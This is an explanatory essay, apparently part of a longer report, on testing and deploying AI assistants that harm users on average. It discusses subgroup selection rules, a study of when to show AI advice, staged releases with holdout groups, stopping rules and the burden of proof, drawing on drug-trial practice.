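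Even if the trial succeeds, the 70 per cent rule harms as many users as it helps, with 210 in each group. Müller and colleagues offer a partial remedy with methods that aim to select only those kinds of user whose own average effect is above a target, so that large gains among experienced users cannot offset losses among beginners. The guarantee depends on an assumption, such as that the effect never falls as experience rises. They explain that without any assumption, a method with this guarantee would almost always select practically nobody when characteristics vary continuously. No method can protect a user who would lose but gives exactly the same answers as someone who would gain. The operator can only tell her that the expected effect was positive given everything anyone knew about her, and that justification is weaker if the operator never told her about the risk.

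### A rule for showing AI advice, tested on new people

*Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) applies some of these steps to a learned rule. The rule selects cases rather than users, determining when a person making a judgement should see an AI model's answer.

One task the researchers studied was spotting fraudulent emails. In an earlier experiment, 300 people had each judged 20 emails, and a random half had seen the AI's prediction for every email. On the emails the researchers set aside for testing, people were right about 79 per cent of the time without the AI and 76 per cent with it. The AI's average effect was harmful, and the researchers looked for the emails on which it did no harm.

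Their program estimated how much the AI's advice would reduce errors on each email, and the rule showed the advice only where that estimate was positive and relatively large. On the existing judgements, the rule reached about 81 per cent accuracy when it could show advice on up to 30 per cent of emails. The researchers tried nine such limits and 81 per cent was the best result, so it probably slightly overstates the rule's accuracy. With higher limits, accuracy fell to slightly below what people had managed without the AI, though the difference was within the margin of error. A simpler rule, which showed advice on the emails that were hardest for a model to classify, never beat showing no advice, which suggests that advice does not necessarily help on hard emails.

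Giacchetta and colleagues also prove a limit on how much damage such a rule can do. Compared with never showing advice, it can raise the error rate by at most

√B × ε − λ × B

Here B is the share of cases in which people see the advice, ε is the typical size of the error in the estimated benefits, and λ is the smallest estimated benefit at which the rule shows advice. If people see the advice in a quarter of cases, the estimates are typically wrong by 10 percentage points, and the rule shows advice whenever the estimate is above zero, the error rate could rise by up to 5 points (√0.25 × 0.1). Requiring an estimated benefit of at least 20 points would lower that limit to zero. A cautious operator can demand such a margin of safety, but it has to guess ε, because nobody observes the true benefit in any single case.

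The researchers then recruited 545 new people for two live studies, one with emails and one with blurry photographs. Some participants chose when to see the AI's answer, up to a limit, and the rule chose for the others. On photographs, where the AI helped on average, the rule did better than the participants' own choices (80 against 77 per cent, p = 0.025). On emails, there was no detectable difference (82 against 83 per cent).

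Neither study had a group that worked without AI, so the live email study cannot show whether the rule does better than switching the advice off. That is the question that matters when advice is harmful on average. The 79 per cent from the earlier experiment is not a fair comparison, because the live study used different people and its own selection of emails.

The live study revealed a problem that had not shown up in the old data. People followed the AI's answer on emails 96 per cent of the time when they had asked for it and 85 per cent of the time when it appeared unasked. If they had followed it every time the rule showed it, their accuracy would have been 85 per cent instead of 82. The program had learned from people who saw advice on every email, and people who see it only occasionally may treat it differently, as the confident users did in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment. That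 is a good reason to test the whole rule on new people, including one group that gets no AI.

### Releasing the assistant in stages

The operator may replace a model before the confirmatory trial testing it ends, so the trial may not show whether a gain lasts. Operators can address this by continuing to randomise after launch. Paskov and colleagues collected remedies from experts, including phased rollouts and fixed versions of a model.

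In a staged release, the operator might offer the assistant to 1 per cent of eligible users, then 10 per cent, then most of them, checking the results before each step. At every stage, a lottery selects some eligible users to go without the assistant for a while. Comparing this holdout with the users who have the assistant shows whether the gain is still there. If the holdout is a tenth of eligible users, detecting an average gain of 0.5 points requires about 3,500 people in the holdout and 31,400 with the assistant.

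Each major update needs its own comparison. An operator with only 10,000 eligible users and the same tenth in the holdout has about a one in three chance of detecting the gain for any one version. It should update less often, or accept that it does not know whether its current version helps. The outcome also has to be measured before the next major update. If a tutor changes every month, the results of an exam that pupils sit in June will come too late to evaluate each version.

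The operator should write down before launch what would make it stop, because checking the results repeatedly without a plan produces false alarms. If an assistant has no effect and an analyst checks five times at equal intervals, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, she will wrongly find an effect about 14 per cent of the time. Drug researchers use stricter thresholds at each look to bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 5 per cent. The international body that harmonises drug regulation published a draft guideline on such trials, ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). A trade publication's account, pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, emphasises that researchers must specify every possible change in advance, including when they would stop for success or futility.

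The operator can reasonably require less evidence to conclude that the assistant is harmful than to conclude that it is successful, since a false alarm deprives users of only a small gain until the assistant returns. Severe events need a separate rule, such as pausing the release after a fixed number of emergencies. The EMA warns that a rare, serious harm may be missing from a subgroup by chance, and it wants assessors to count such harms from the whole trial against the subgroup unless there is a reason not to. If two people outside the selected group were seriously harmed in the original trial, the operator should assume that selected users face the same danger until it has evidence that they do not.

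One ethical objection to holdouts is that they deprive some eligible users of an assistant that the operator believes would help them. In the example, 3,500 people each miss half a point, or 1,750 points in total. But suppose the share of gainers among customers has fallen to 20 per cent. The 31,400 users with the assistant then lose about 0.4 points each, or around 12,600 in total, and without a holdout this loss might go unnoticed.

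The lottery is easier to defend if the operator tells people about it when they sign up, lets them leave, and gives the holdout group access later if the results are good. Taking an assistant away from existing users can harm them, particularly if it is a companion, since some of Kirk and colleagues' participants were sad to part from theirs. For companion products, the operator should draw the holdout group only from new users.

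### Keeping refused users out

Doctors test the tumour before prescribing a drug like gefitinib. When a treatment works only in patients with a marker, the FDA normally expects an approved test for that marker to accompany the drug. An operator would similarly need to measure the error rate of its sign-up check when people know the rule and want to get in.

The 70 per cent rule works only if it keeps out most of the people it refuses. It produces a net gain of 210 points per 1,000 users, but the 580 people it refuses would lose a total of 1,110 points if they used the system. If a random 19 per cent of them got in anyway, their losses would cancel the gain. For the questionnaire that selects 250 users, 42 per cent of those refused would have to get in, so greater accuracy also gives some protection against cheating. The FDA has a similar worry about drugs that help only a small share of patients.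 If a tenth of patients have the marker and doctors prescribe the drug widely to the rest, the total harm could exceed the benefit.

A harder objection is that refusing users may achieve nothing, because they will open a competitor's assistant instead. A trial can test this by letting the control group use any other tools they like, so that the assistant is compared with what refused users would actually do. An assistant that harms people compared with having no AI might be harmless compared with a rival product, and then refusing users would protect nobody. That result would be a reason to make assistants safer across the industry, but it would not show that this assistant is good for its users.

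### Fixing the assistant instead

Many assistants could be made less harmful, and a good enough change would make it unnecessary to turn anyone away. In the earlier example, giving everyone a safer version did almost three times as much good as giving the original only to the users selected by the 70 per cent rule.

The safer version would also be easier to test. Its average effect on all users is +0.6, which a trial can detect with about 4,360 people per arm. Since every user is eligible, the operator needs about 8,700 people in total, whereas testing the rule would require screening 29,900. It usually makes sense to test a plausible fix first.

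Someone in favour of selecting users can reply that a plausible fix still has to be made to work. Designers may not know which feature causes the harm, and removing the harm may also remove the benefit. Medicine has accepted a dangerous treatment for selected patients on similar grounds. The FDA's enrichment guidance describes clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that causes a potentially fatal blood disorder in more than 1 per cent of patients. The manufacturer had to show a clear advantage over safer drugs, so it tested clozapine in hospital patients with a history of responding poorly to other drugs who had also just failed to respond to six weeks on one of them. On a general rating of their condition, 71 per cent of those given clozapine improved, compared with 37 per cent of those given an older drug. The FDA approved clozapine for patients whom other drugs had not helped.

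An operator could follow the same course by giving everyone the safer version first and offering the original only to users it had not helped. The operator would still need a randomised comparison among those users. In a trial of the blood pressure drug captopril, patients entered because a combination of three other drugs had failed to control their blood pressure. About a quarter of those who stayed on the same three drugs then responded to them. If the researchers had switched everyone to captopril, they would have credited it with improvements that would have happened anyway. Similarly, a pupil who learned little from the safer tutor last month may do better next month with either version.

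To show that no better option exists, the operator should compare the original assistant with the best alternative for the users the operator plans to serve. Comparing the original with no assistant shows only that it is better than nothing.

### Who has to prove it

European law puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to sell a drug, because regulators must refuse the drug if the company has not adequately substantiated its benefit. Software companies usually launch a product before they learn about its effects.

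That habit is defensible for a product whose effects nobody has measured, since requiring a trial before every release would delay many useful things. The defence is much weaker once a trial has found harm on average, because anyone who wants to serve a particular group is then claiming that the group is an exception to the best evidence available. The operator also has the users, the data and control over the product, and it earns money from the people it serves. When an assistant is beneficial on average, the burden of proof shifts to whoever wants to exclude a group.

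How sure should the operator be before it serves anyone? Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either the 70 per cent rule works as estimated, and the users it selects gain 0.5 points on average, or the search found nothing, and they lose 0.9 points like everyone else. If the probability that the rule works is q, serving them does good on balance only when

0.5q > 0.9 × (1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 64 per cent. An operator that counts harms more heavily than gains would have to be surer still. Before a confirmatory trial, little in the history of subgroups discovered after a disappointing result would justify confidence that high. The operator could still offer the assistant to volunteers inside the trial, where half of them would go without it and somebody would be counting the harm.
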